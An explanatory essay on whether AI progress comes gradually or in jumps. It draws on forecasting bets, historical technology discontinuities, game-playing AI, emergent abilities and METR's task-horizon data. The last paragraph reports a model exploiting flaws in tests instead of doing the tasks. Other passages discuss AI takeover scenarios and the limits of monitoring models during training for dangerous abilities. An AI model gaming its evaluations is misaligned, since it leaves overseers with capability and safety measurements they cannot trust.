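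Mathematics gave a cleaner test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his and Yudkowsky's forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal above 16 per cent. Willison (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold, but failed to solve the sixth problem. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, because he had given a gold medal at least twice the probability Christiano did.

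AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad sooner than Christiano expected, but it passed through intermediate levels on the way, which weakens the evidence for a jump. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, an earlier version of Google's system solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad in May, and older models seemed close to doing so.

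The forecast that would best separate the two views is about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. It hasn't happened yet, and both noticed that Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only if the world ended first.

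AI revenue partly solves this problem. Suppose someone who expects a sudden break thinks that yearly revenue from general AI systems could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion when the break comes, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. If revenue passes $100 billion without a break, four of the six are ruled out, and the odds of gradual change over a sudden break should triple, because gradual change required revenue to keep rising. The objection is that someone can expect a sudden break without forecasting anything about earlier products, just as a physicist can't work out how quickly tritium decays from the conservation of energy. Almost everyone expected AI to earn billions from work such as translation. The evidence is harder to dismiss as revenue approaches the trillions, because AI would then have changed much of the world before the supposed break.

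### How a lead could become decisive without a jump

Christiano also applies the investment argument to conquest. If a certain sum would train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have trained an AI able to transform the world, and somebody would have done so for the profits. By the same reasoning, a rival could have gained a large military advantage earlier and for less money, and used it to stop the eventual leader. A system that could easily overpower today's armies might fail against defenders whose AI is nearly as good.

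Yudkowsky replies that this assumes everyone can control the most powerful AI they can build, and that no laboratory is far ahead of the others. In the scenario he fears, an AI rapidly improves itself and invents technology that systems from six months earlier could not have come close to inventing.

But the protection that nearly equal rivals provide depends on how fast everyone is advancing. Suppose we measure ability by how much useful work a laboratory's AI can do, and ten rivals all follow the leader's path six months behind.

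| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability relative to one rival | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times | 10% |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 12% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 22% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 86% |

None of these curves contains a jump, and the leader is six months ahead in every row. If rivals depend only on their own research, faster progress turns the same lead into a larger gap in ability. With slow progress the leader is barely ahead of anyone, but with monthly doubling it can do about six times as much as all its rivals together. A rival would see this coming and could try to shorten the lead by copying published methods, stealing the leader's software or paying to use its systems. The leader could keep its best systems secret or buy up the chips that others need.

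The leader also has to turn ability into power before the delay runs out. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, but building enough factories to equip an army could take two years. If the leader is six months ahead when construction starts, its rivals would have systems as good as those it started with for the last eighteen months of the work.

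## How often have technologies jumped, and how did machines pass people at games?

Arguments about thresholds and missing skills explain how a sudden gain could happen, but not how often one does. To find out, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt advances in the history of technology, partly by offering a bounty, and looked for data to test them. It ended up with 38 measures of progress, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results.

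AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group again measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had passed since the last record. A metric that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend all at once therefore shows no jump.

Grace counted ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of earlier progress. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps, or jumps from trends too irregular to extrapolate. Of the 38 measures, 20 had a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and 12 had one worth over a century that clearly departed from the old trend. Grace wrote that this was more than she had expected, though still not many. This somewhat weakens the group's claim, in its work on AGI, that large jumps are very rare.

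### Bombs, aircraft and missiles

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an advance that would have taken some 7,000 years at the earlier rate of progress.

Four of the ten large jumps were in measures of transatlantic speed. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken about 350 years. Yet aircraft had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the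 first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet. When aircraft could finally fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, sixteen years of gains in speed counted towards the record all at once.

Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to reach another continent. When the Soviet Union first successfully tested such a missile in 1957, the record speed for sending a weapon across the Atlantic rose from under 300 knots to about 10,000, equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace thinks that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the jump.

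These two cases seem to fit the uneven skills argument closely. Range was the aircraft's last weakness for crossing the ocean, and by the time engineers fixed it, aircraft were already much faster than ships. AI Impacts had set the argument aside, provided it had not missed a pattern of such jumps. Two of its ten largest cases fit the pattern, and Grace asks whether it is common.

### What the choice of measure does

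Whether a technology jumped can depend on the measure, as it does for the first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858. Ships took over a week to carry a message from New York to London. The cable could send 98 words in 16 hours, so for a 140-character message it was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

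The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed a steeper curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve predicted later ship sizes poorly, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

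Jumps were also concentrated in certain kinds of measure. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), 16 measures described features of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six others measured how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a jump of more than a century. This gives some support to the idea that investment smooths progress in the things people care about, although six is a small number and people also cared about crossing the Atlantic quickly.

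Progress was often faster after a jump. In 15 of the 38 measures the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

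### Missed cases and base rates

The researchers searched for jumps, so their 38 measures are not a fair sample, and AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. Other features of the method lower the count. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data, and a measure needs at least two earlier data points before a new one can count as a jump.

One critic, commenting on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, a sample he considered random enough, and judged that 12 plausibly contained a big discontinuity. These included powered flight, radar, cheap aluminium, the printing press and the transistor. His judgments were impressions, however, and some look weaker against data. One reply cited data showing that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after the transistor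 that made integrated circuits possible. After the printing press, the output of books in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, which is faster growth more than a jump. AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in three.

Another commenter suggested a 1976 invention as a possible jump. It let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap, which hadn't clearly been possible before. Someone pointed out in reply that a clumsier method already existed. Without that earlier method, AI Impacts would have had to exclude the case as a first appearance.

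On average, large, clear jumps made up 14 per cent of all the progress in a measure, which may be the study's most useful number for AI. If human level is just another point on such a measure, the chance that a large jump carries AI past it is about 14 per cent, and probably less because of how the researchers chose their cases. Counted by time, the chance of a large jump is far lower, about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade, because many of the records include long periods in which little happened. AI is not in such a period, so the first figure seems the better guide. But both figures are for jumps of more than a century's progress, and a jump of five years' progress in AI could matter a great deal.

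### From beginner to champion

Only two of the 38 measures concerned AI, one for recognizing objects in photographs and one for chess, and neither jumped by ten years.

Games are small, complete examples of people losing their lead to machines, with scores recorded throughout. AI Impacts estimated when machines reached the range of human ability in several games and when they surpassed the best players.

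| Game | Beginner level | Top of the human range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 |

The early dates are rough. The one for chess comes from an unsourced diagram by Moravec, and the one for StarCraft, a computer war game, comes from conversations with people who write programs to play it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the end of the chess crossing nine years after Deep Blue's victory, because winning one match does not make a machine the stronger player in general. In 2002 and 2003, three matches between leading players and commercial programs ended in draws. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

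On the Elo rating scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Constantin (2017), in *Performance trends in AI*, points out that steady Elo gains therefore mean exponential growth in the odds of winning, so progress that looks gradual in ratings might look abrupt in results. In chess, the change in results still wasn't very abrupt. The best program on the Swedish list was rated 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, and the leaders gained about 58 points a year from then until 2006. At that rate, if those ratings are comparable with human ones, a program would have needed about 13 years to go from scoring a tenth of the points against the champion to scoring nine-tenths.

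The jump in chess ratings mentioned earlier is also smaller than it first appears. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates it to 2008 and puts it at four years' worth of progress at the previous rate, but some of that came from the Swedish testers moving to faster computers.

StarCraft went differently. For most of the game's twenty years, small teams and hobbyists wrote the programs. DeepMind announced its project in November 2016, and in December 2018 its system, AlphaStar, beat a strong professional by five games to none. A researcher writing for Game Developer had expected professional-level play to take several more years. According to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), AlphaStar was not yet the best player in the world, and how it compares with people depends on how fast it is allowed to issue commands. By October 2019 it could beat 99.8 per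 cent of human players (Fortune, *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2*, 2019).

### Did AlphaGo break its trend?

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The president of the British Go Association called the first result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had thought such a victory was about a decade away. Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go, in a passage collected on Issa Rice's wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. If so, we can learn little about how well a system's technical predecessors performed from a list of them.

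Just before the match with Lee, Brundage traced much of AlphaGo's gain to hardware and effort in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program, and 15 to 20 people worked on it. Adding hardware alone raised its rating from about 2200, an amateur's level, to well over 3000, a professional's. The smallest version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, another Go program. Rival programs were also improving quickly by then. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best people in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off.

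AlphaGo probably broke the trend in the strength of publicly known Go programs. Brundage suggests it came perhaps a few years early, while those who shared Coulom's view would say a decade. Even a decade would barely count as a jump on AI Impacts' scale, and the break would be smaller if the programs were compared on equal hardware.

The hardware explanation can still allow for sudden jumps. Go programs had taken over thirty years to reach this point partly because nobody had spent much on them, and a company that decided to spend more could take a program from amateur to professional level by using more machines. Brundage thinks that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same method might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one jump. That fits Christiano's view that AlphaGo came from a large laboratory entering a neglected field.

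Progress didn't slow at the human level either. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which would have taken chess programs about six years at their average pace.

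### People and chess engines

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men consulted computers during the games. Kasparov had proposed the format, called advanced chess, to show that a person guiding a computer was stronger than either alone, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). People later called such partnerships centaurs.

For some years the evidence supported him. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. The blog post *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* says they won because they knew what to ask each machine and when to overrule it. In the same year Arno Nickel, a grandmaster at correspondence chess, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, in a match that lasted many months.

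The economist Tyler Cowen, who followed these contests closely, wrote in a post that as of 2008 a person with a computer generally beat a computer alone in a 90-minute chess game, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*. The person could save the chess program time by ruling out whole sets of moves, and could compare the advice of different programs. So people still made computers stronger players for at least two years after chess programs had passed the best humans in rating.

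Cowen's later Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), describes a narrower job for the person, who rarely added chess judgement of their own and mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed.

A player's contribution to a team with a chess engine could shrink to nothing as engines improve. Suppose a player overrules the engine 100 times and each decision matters equally. If the player is right 60 times, the team gains. If a better engine leaves the player right only 40 times, the team would do better if the player stopped overruling it. The player can always stop, so a sensible team is never much weaker than its engine, and the player's contribution falls to zero and stays there.

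It is harder to say when human-computer teams lost their advantage over computers alone. Cowen thought the advantage was fading when Business Insider reported his post, yet a 2014 article on Optum's website still described the team as stronger than any computer. After DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) declared that the partnership had ended. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment reposted in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), estimated that it had lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. Counting from León to 2017 gives almost two decades for chess, but counting from the open tournaments of the mid-2000s gives a figure close to Gwern's.

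The difference between the two games makes sense if a person can add something to an engine's play until the engine leads the best human by a certain margin. If that margin is 600 points, chess engines, gaining 58 points a year, would need about ten years to reach it. AlphaGo, at its 2017 pace, would have needed about eight months.

Some people think a human partner may still improve a chess engine's play. Correspondence players, who have days to think about each move and may use engines, still compete with one another, and sceptics have complained that people dismiss the human contribution with more confidence than the evidence allows. The sceptics' own evidence is also thin, and much of it is old. A fair test would have to give the engine alone as much computing power as the whole team gets, because otherwise any advantage the team has might come from extra hardware rather than the person.

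Draws make it almost impossible to tell from results whether people add a little or nothing. The strongest correspondence players now draw most of their games, apparently because play is close to perfect. If neither side makes a losing mistake, a person who improves a few moves can't turn them into wins.

The strength of chess programs changed very little when human partners stopped improving their play. The Swedish ratings in AI Impacts' study run from 1984 to 2018, which covers the whole period when people and programs played as teams, and they show no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Choosing between programs mattered again once engines began to work on different principles, but Cowen notes that a program now makes the choice. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, observes that more people play chess than ever before and that the world championship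 draws larger audiences. Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, suggest that AI has arguably improved human players instead of replacing them.

### Why chess is a poor guide to the last domain

One commenter on Gwern's view objected that we can learn little about the rest of life from a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured people. The chess teams are a good reason not to assume that a partnership will last because it works today, but we can't tell from them how long partnerships will last in medicine or law.

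A bigger difference is that a chess engine never needed a person in order to play. The first complete program, in 1957, could finish a game by itself, though it played badly, and the people who joined later engines made them somewhat stronger. Taking away optional help that has already dwindled can't produce a jump. But if an AI can do 99 per cent of a job and must wait for a person to do the rest, ending that dependence could produce one, as when an aeroplane can first carry enough fuel to reach Ireland.

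Winning at chess also gave machines no power over anything else. When Rybka overtook Kasparov, people still designed the chips, ran the power stations and decided what the computer would do next. The same was true after Go and StarCraft. So far, people have lost each domain while still leading in others. A system that overtook them in the last domain would be the first not limited by their lead elsewhere.

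## Do abilities appear suddenly as AI models improve?

Chess programs improved fairly steadily for decades. In 2022 it looked as though language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, might behave differently. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extending the scores of the smaller models.

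One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. Another test was to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about three times as many parameters.

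### The mirage reply

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets four digits out of five right scores zero, just like a model that writes nonsense. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models were right slightly more often than chance.

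They also examined the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed to find in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model rated the right option highest, and none otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, and that small models were getting better at predicting the text of the right answer while their test scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which penalises a model more the further its stated probabilities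 are from the truth.

However, a smoother score isn't always a better measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model's Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. If each question has four options, all equally likely to be correct, a model that is always certain of the first option gets an average penalty of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of a quarter gets half that penalty, 0.75, even though it knows no more about the answers.

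As evidence of what AI can do, these papers are now mostly of historical interest, since current systems do well on such tests. The dispute is still useful because it mixed up three separate questions: whether some underlying measure improves smoothly, whether the ability people want improves smoothly, and whether anyone could have predicted the result. The answers can differ. Astronomers can date a solar eclipse centuries ahead even though it darkens the sky within minutes, and a share price can drift slowly to a level nobody expected.

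### A chain with no room for error

Schaeffer and colleagues base their explanation on simple arithmetic. If a model gets each of a task's L steps right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is p^L.

| Accuracy at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
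| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps. A model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, which gives the last column when s is one half. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can manage. Improving accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short questions while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially.

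How quickly success rises in calendar time depends on how fast the error rate falls. When errors are rare, the chance of completing a task of L steps is close to e^(−Lq), where q is the error rate at each step. Success rises from one in a thousand to one in ten when the error rate falls threefold, and from 10 to 90 per cent when it falls a further 22-fold. These ratios are the same for any long chain of steps, so making a task longer delays the rise without making it steeper.

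If the error rate halves every year, the success rate takes about 19 months to rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and about four and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If the error rate halves every four months, these rises take about six months and 18 months, which is fast but not sudden.

The early graphs made the rise look more abrupt than this because they had few points. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and much of the rise could easily occur between those two sizes.

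### When only the whole answer is useful

A jump can matter even if the scoring rule explains it, because people often need the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, objects to counting wrong digits because an answer with a single wrong digit can be off by 7,000. An intruder who must complete 32 steps to take over a computer network may gain little from completing 20. In such cases the strict score tracks what a system can achieve, whereas the smooth score gives credit for partial results that few people want.

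Quanta Magazine likewise reported that other scientists did not think the mirage paper had fully disposed of emergence.

How much a mistake matters depends on how easily somebody can find it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will make one mistake, on average, in a 20-step task. If a person can spot and correct it in a minute, the model already saves most of the work, and its value will rise smoothly as it improves. If finding the mistake takes as long as doing the whole task, the model is nearly useless until it hardly ever makes mistakes.

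AI systems can also check their own work. Suppose a model that is right 90 per cent of the time tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. If its mistakes are independent, its accuracy at each step rises to 97.2 per cent, and its success over 20 steps rises from 12 to 57 per cent, without any change to the model itself. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to make a model's arithmetic reliable while it computes MD5, a function that turns any text into a short code. The recorded run is 196 steps long. With 99 per cent accuracy per step and no checking, a run of that length would succeed only 14 per cent of the time.

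A model must make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reaches this accuracy by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces, which the model handles one at a time, and by treating a badly formatted answer as a sign that the reasoning may be wrong too. This works best when somebody can divide the task up in advance. The method also uses voting among repeated answers, which fails if the model misunderstands a step in the same way every time.

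Real models also depart from the formula in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, fell below 50 per cent success within 15 turns. Performance fell partly because the conversations grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to the second effect.

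Models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this problem. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one go, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. If the chain formula held, the error rate at each step fell from at least 16 per cent to less than 0.7 per cent. A change of that size would still have been visible if correct steps had been counted instead of correct totals. It came from a new way of using and training models, which no graph of test scores against model size could have shown in advance.

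### Identical training, different results

Researchers have since looked for jumps that appear however performance is scored, and have found some in small models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not.

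As the models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the proportion of models that succeeded rose much more gradually. Whether success was possible at all did change abruptly. One-layer models never succeeded, however wide the researchers made them.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5. They replaced its last layers with random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies of the version with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero, while the others reached at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly 25 per cent or better. The split remained when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, so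 strict scoring had not created it. The breakthrough was modest, however, because the models were mostly learning to answer in the required format.

Developers usually train a very large model only once, so an apparent threshold may be partly due to luck. Suppose five successive models have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning some skill. Anyone who tests one model of each size will see the skill appear suddenly, and may see it vanish in the next model. But if there are 1,000 such skills and each model learns them independently, the five models will have about 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 of them, so overall ability will rise smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly. The total would jump only if a single skill were needed for a large share of the others.

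### Sudden learning within one training run

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times with different random seeds. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to learn this earlier, though the timing varied between runs.

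In the training run shown, the probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed tiny, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1 per cent of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict right-or-wrong scoring did not cause this jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy then did nearly as well as the later one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Several statistics of the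 model's output shifted together as it went from producing fragments to words.

People outside the company don't see abilities appear suddenly during training, because developers release finished models. These jumps matter most to a developer that tests a model partway through training to check that it has not become dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that such tests reveal little about the finished model if an ability can appear after a little more training. It adds that the mechanism behind a sudden ability may develop gradually, in which case monitoring the mechanism could provide a warning.

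*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the emergence of an ability can be predicted, using 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds. The ability was induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B expects B the next time it sees A. An attention head that looks at the previous word forms first, and its appearance gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training run. The models' overall prediction error gave at best 50 steps' warning. In a three-month run, 15 per cent would be about two weeks, though nobody has shown that the method works on large models.

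Howe also designed a training language in which the same head was useful for something else. With that language, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms, but choosing that condition required knowing how induction works.

### Predicting a jump from smaller models

Most prediction methods try to forecast a large model's abilities before it is trained, with mixed results so far. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably with scale, and note that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they predict text equally well, even abilities nobody could have named in advance. Overall progress may therefore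 be smooth and measurable even though its consequences are hard to foresee.

Testing models repeatedly on the same task can reveal a trend even when they almost always fail. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, which can detect very small chances of success. But detecting a success rate of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 attempts.

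van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a cheaper way, which is to give the models help. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measured how its score rose as the help increased. More help had much the same effect as a larger model. From scores at many levels of help, they could estimate what a larger model would do with none.

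Their best test used the Delphi series of models and a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, every model trained with fewer than 10^22 arithmetic operations scored between about 0.5 and 2 per cent. The largest, trained with 10^23, scored 25.9 per cent. The researchers predicted its score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's total. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, help reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

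This is good evidence that an apparent jump can be predictable. But the largest model already existed, so the researchers were reconstructing a known result. The forecasts also relied on averaging several runs of most of the smaller models. With one run at each size, the average error was about 10 points instead of 3.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' method and Howe's both require researchers to know what they are looking for. The first needs a test with worked solutions, and the second needs an ability whose inner mechanism somebody already understands. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that AI's last great weakness may be learning a job over six months as a person does. That ability meets neither condition so far. A developer could therefore forecast every exam score accurately and still not foresee when a model will be able to learn on the job.

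## Does AI master work tasks one group at a time or all together?

Unlike exam questions, which have known answers and take minutes, paid work can take days, and often nobody knows the answer beforehand. Two research groups have tested AI on work tasks of widely varying lengths, and their results suggest different patterns of progress. In one set of data, models nearly always succeed at short tasks and nearly always fail at long ones, and the boundary moves to longer tasks every few months. In the other, length makes little difference, and models improve at short and long tasks together. Under the first pattern, AI could go from useless to competent at a particular group of tasks within a few years. Under the second, nearly everyone would see it get somewhat better each year.

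### How METR measures a time horizon

The first set of data comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. An AI system then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

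The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours, because most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all of them come with clear instructions and have results that a computer can score. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project.

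Task length only partly explains which tasks a model can do. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon at the time, about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell within that range.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and found that the horizon had grown faster, doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and just over three and a half hours for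 GPT-5.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase should have taken about five and a half months, but it took about three. By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuities, Opus 4.6 was therefore roughly a quarter of a year ahead of the trend.

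Later progress is hard to measure because the test has too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable, and according to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The time people need for long tasks is also uncertain, because METR measured it for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

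How METR analyses its results matters more as fewer tasks remain that models can't do. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

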